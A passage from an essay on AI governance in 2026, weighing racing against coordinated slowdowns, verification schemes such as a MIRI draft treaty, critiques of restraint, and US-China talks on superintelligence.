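so it should go slowly if v is above about 11. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 30 percent, v would have to be above about 43. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a reason to race against a slower rival only if he thinks their victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, or that slowing down achieves little.

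Carlsmith acknowledges that real governments may not fit the model. A leader who doesn't believe that AI could escape human control will race regardless and won't want an agreement. Carlsmith supports a lot of effort to make restraint possible, but he rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

### How to verify a joint slowdown

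Within one country, the government can make rules and check whether companies follow them. Carlsmith thinks a company that risks killing everyone should have to prove its case at least as thoroughly as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, since they could see whether a training run had stopped. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions their independence, reporting that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose has a reason not to upset its client, so it would be better for a regulator to choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

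Agreements between countries are much harder to enforce, because no world government can punish cheats. Carlsmith mentions an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a stranger idea that countries could build data centres in ways that leave them open to attack if cooperation breaks down. Verification has one big advantage in AI, because the most powerful systems need huge numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers.

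The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on this in a draft treaty from November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (leading AI chips in 2023) into monitored sites. They would also track new chips and check what people used them for. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

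The limit on computing wouldn't work for long by itself. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after about two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took ten times as much computing. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the most troubling part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need informants, interviews and intelligence services to find forbidden research. The treaty would also bind universities and small companies whose work is far from the frontier. MIRI admits that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

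The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a different negotiated slowdown, called Plan A. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and that the two governments should then negotiate. If China seems determined to race whatever the United States offers, under Plan B the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

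Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so in his view Amodei can't reduce the risk that far with domestic rules alone. This fits ChinaTalk's estimate, which supports a unilateral slowdown of months but not years. The short lead also makes the opening pause in Plan A risky, since the pause uses up some of the lead that Plan B would need. A short deadline for the negotiations would make the pause safer.

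Plan A would need verification at least as good as MIRI's for as long as frontier research continued. Inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training inside working data centres, which is harder than confirming that a building is switched off. They would also see things that companies and armies want to hide. Each country might accept a somewhat weaker check to keep its secrets, but it would then risk the kind of secret cheating that the Soviet Union got away with under the Biological Weapons Convention.

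### The case against a slowdown

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute funded by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. He told WKAR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026) that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can easily afford audits while small ones can't.

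These objections are stronger against some rules than others. If a limit applied only to models more capable than today's best, Bellamy's institute could catch up while the leaders waited. It would be worse off under a rule that kept every developer at its current level, or one that required every small developer to pay for the same audits. A rule with a high threshold avoids most of these problems, although small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous.

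American competition law is another obstacle to joint restraint. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors conspiring to restrict output. A law on joint research gives companies only partial protection. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI. So a company can lawfully stop alone, which may achieve little, but may be sued if it arranges for its rivals to stop too. Congress could fix this by making the limits compulsory or by exempting such agreements from competition law.

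The danger of concentrated power is more serious. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. An international system strong enough to stop secret AI projects would need extensive surveillance, and one that also allowed safety research might put the world's most advanced AI in a few hands. He considers this one of the main ways restraint could do more harm than good. Limits on the inspectors' powers and an expiry date for the treaty would help, but a government that controls the only advanced AI may not give it up when the treaty expires.

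A long slowdown would also delay benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In Bostrom's model, such losses can count heavily for people alive today. A six-week pause postpones a cure by about six weeks at most, but a decades-long treaty could postpone it beyond the lifetimes of most people who need it. MIRI's draft would still let scientists use current systems, which would preserve some of the benefit.

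### Governments in the autumn of 2026

Governments have done much less than the companies asked for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking walking tree. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

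On 30 November, Amodei published his proposals for legislation, which include risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. These proposals go well beyond what the companies supported in 2023, but each company is free to continue development until they become law.

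In September the United States and China agreed to open what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

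Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while their governments were still arguing about AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement concerns how AI is used and doesn't require either country to slow its research.

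Trump said at the same summit that people had to be careful with superintelligence. He also said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he has also urged countries to use open-source AI, which would be hard to limit once people had downloaded it. A treaty like MIRI's would need both men to change their minds. Exchanging test methods is a much smaller step, though it would give each government some practice judging what the other says about its AI.
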